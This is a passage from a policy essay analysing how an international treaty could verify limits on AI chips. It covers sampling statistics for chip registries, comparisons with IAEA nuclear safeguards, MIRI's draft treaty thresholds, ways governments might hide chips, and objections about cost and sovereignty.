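With 1% missing and 300 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. The length of the list hardly matters, so 300 checks could reveal that 202,000 chips were missing from a list of 20.2 million. Smaller losses require far more work:

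| Chips missing from a list of 1 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 17 | 162,000 |

The last row matters because MIRI's draft covers any cluster of more than 16 H100e. Random checks can deter the theft of thousands of chips, but they do little to prevent the loss of two or three servers. Inspectors would need seals, cameras or a full count to guard against losses that small.

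A sample also gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are missing. If inspectors fail to find three of 300 chips, the true share missing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, or between about 40,000 and 580,000 chips on a list of 20.2 million. Recording errors can also make chips appear to be missing. If clerks had entered the wrong location for 1% of chips, inspectors would fail to find an average of three chips in each sample of 300, even if nobody had taken any.

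The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips from the whole list. Visiting a few sites and checking many chips at each would be cheaper, but it could easily miss losses concentrated at a few sites. If a country has 100 sites of equal size and all the missing chips come from one of them, inspectors who visit ten sites have only a 10% chance of visiting that one. Owners must also be unable to move chips between sites once they know which sites the inspectors have chosen.

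A sample drawn from the register can only contain registered chips, however large it is. Suppose a government registers 1 million chips and hides another 200,000. Inspectors could find all 1 million and correctly conclude that no registered chips are missing. The IAEA distinguishes between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and checking listed items tests only whether it is correct. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret enrichment program.

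To test whether a register is complete, inspectors have to check it against other evidence, such as manufacturers' sales records or chips that turn up in repair shops and police seizures. If 20 of 200 repaired chips were absent from the register, it would probably be missing about a tenth of the chips that pass through those shops. But chips in a secret government facility might never reach a repair shop.

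### Where the comparison with nuclear material holds

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments would have to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material. The comparison works best for production and inspection. Both fissile material and advanced chips come from a few large plants, and a country needs a lot of either to do what an agreement would forbid. Inspectors would also use similar equipment. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in place worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

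Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate, numbered objects and a careful count can be exact. Plutonium in a processing plant flows through pipes as a liquid, so operators have to measure it, and every measurement has some error. A plant that processed eight tonnes a year and measured it to within 1% could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb.

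Lost chips are much harder to find than lost nuclear material, which gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at close range. An AI server looks like any other computer from a distance. Ownership also differs, because private companies bought millions of chips before anyone proposed tracking them.

An owner can also violate an agreement without moving any chips. A government that wants to make a bomb from civilian plutonium has to take the plutonium out of its declared use, which should leave a gap in the material balance. But a data center can run a forbidden training job overnight and still have every chip in place the next morning. A registry alone is therefore enough only for a rule on how much computing power someone may own. To enforce limits on how owners use their chips, inspectors also have to monitor what the chips run.

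Finally, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability has been falling quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third each year, which would leave it at about 4% after three years. Even if hidden chips failed at 9% a year, about 75% would still work after three years, and they could train a model that would have required about 20 times the computing power of the whole hidden stock at the start. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient, but compliance with that ban would be even harder to verify than the number of chips.

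### The treaty drafted at MIRI

The draft sets its limits in operations and in H100e:

| Limit | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10^24 operations | No one may train a new model |
| More than 10^23 operations | No one may train an existing model further |
| More than 10^22 operations | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 16 H100e in one cluster | The chips must be in a declared, monitored site |

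These limits are strict. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict the scale at which training becomes dangerous.

The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed, the 202,000 H100e missed by a 1% counting error would reach 10^24 in less than an hour and a half, so a registry accurate to 1% would not be nearly accurate enough to enforce this treaty. A higher training limit would make gaps less dangerous. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^27 operations, which the same chips would need about two months to reach.

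Scher and colleagues say that few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. But the draft would affect many organizations, because one server with eight B200s counts as about 20 H100 equivalents. It also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which five B300s exceed.

Governments would have 120 days to find all covered clusters, register them and bring them under monitoring. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership. Smaller clusters might have to move to a monitored site, where their owners could use them remotely. The deadline conflicts with a schedule in the draft's appendix. Under that schedule, governments find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but take up to two years to find the smallest. The appendix schedule is more realistic, but a slower search gives owners more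 time to hide chips.

The treaty's technical body would monitor the production of new processors and HBM, as well as packaging, testing and server assembly. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally trade chips with each other, but transfers of chipmaking equipment would need agreement from the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China.

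Scher and colleagues justify this difference partly by saying that chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for much longer. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because customers still rent A100s more than six years after the chip's release, and few young chips fail. A country that imported chips as a treaty member and then left could probably use most of them for several more years.

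The assumed lifetime matters even more for another clause, which lets the Executive Council limit yearly production to an amount that replaces aging chips and allows modest growth. For a stock of 53 million H100e, the number of replacements would be:

| Yearly loss | Replacements allowed per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5 million H100e |
| 9% | 4.8 million H100e |
| 26% (a constant rate of 0.3) | 13.8 million H100e |

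The last figure is about what the whole world bought in 2025. If the council assumed that loss rate when the true rate was 1%, the limit would allow the stock to grow by about a quarter in the first year. The council could avoid assuming a rate by allowing one new chip for each certificate of destruction.

### New chips and hidden ones

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They ask what happens to each task as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

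They find that tracking new chips remains feasible at small scales. Inspectors follow each chip separately from the factory, so the method works the same way whether a violation requires 100,000 chips or 100. But smaller thefts during transport become more useful to a violator, and a secret factory for less advanced chips might eventually become possible. They expect such a factory to be easier to find than the small sites that could use its chips. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether.

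In contrast, they conclude that finding hidden old chips becomes infeasible at small scales, because a small cluster looks like ordinary commercial activity in satellite images and power records. But if governments tracked all new chips, they would only need to search for chips made before the treaty began.

Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for international limits on AI, so their pessimism about hidden chips is presumably not what they hoped to conclude. Their conclusion about new chips deserves more caution, because they assume that each government enforces the rules honestly at home and don't analyze how the United States and China would check each other.

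A government could falsify a factory's records. Suppose a plant packages 1 million chips a year and 90% of them work, but it reports that only 85% do. It could then remove 50,000 working chips and record them as scrap. Packaging yields vary enough that 85% would look plausible. Inspectors would have to watch chips being tested and rejects being destroyed, as well as count the finished chips.

Employees may be the best source of information about hidden chips, because a large secret data center needs builders, suppliers, technicians and researchers. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send relevant employees on short, regular visits to a building the inspectors control, where they could report a violation in private. Routine visits would hide who had reported something. The method becomes less reliable when a project needs only a few loyal people, which is also when physical searches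 work worst.

### Objections

The cost depends mainly on the number of sites. The IAEA monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which is a comparable workload. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, or 14 to 43 times as many as the IAEA covers. Most of them contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that. Moving small clusters into shared sites would reduce the number of inspections, but owners or governments would have to pay for the move. A registry for clusters above 1,000 H100e would be much cheaper than one for clusters above 16. It would still cover most of the world's AI computing power if, as Scher and colleagues say, relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of chips.

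Companies and armed forces also have reasons to keep their chips secret. Baker and colleagues reply that a list of owners is much less sensitive than information about what the chips compute, which could reveal the design of a model. They acknowledge that an enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

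That precedent is less reassuring for MIRI's draft, because Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where other countries could more easily disable them. A government that feared an attack would have a strong reason to keep some chips off the list. Baker and colleagues suggest deterrence and physical protection, which might reassure a nuclear power but would do little for a smaller country.

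The draft also asks governments to give up a lot of sovereignty. A French company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 operations in France would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the IAEA and the resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, but those resident inspectors work for the American government. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow gave both sides similar rights, whereas most members of this treaty would accept inspections without having a seat on its council. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and political barriers out of their analysis but say these may stop enforcement before any technical limit does.

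Countries that refused to join could not normally buy new chips from members, though they could still rent monitored ones. This would put strong pressure on most countries, because a few potential members control the supply. The pressure would not work on China, which makes its own chips, or on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's supply, so the plan needs both to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

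An export ban would also leave non-members with the chips they already had, most of which would probably keep working for years. If a country used those chips to develop banned AI, the draft proposes sanctions first and then unspecified measures to disrupt the work. The threat of disruption might persuade some countries to join, but it could also start the kind of conflict that arms control is meant to prevent.
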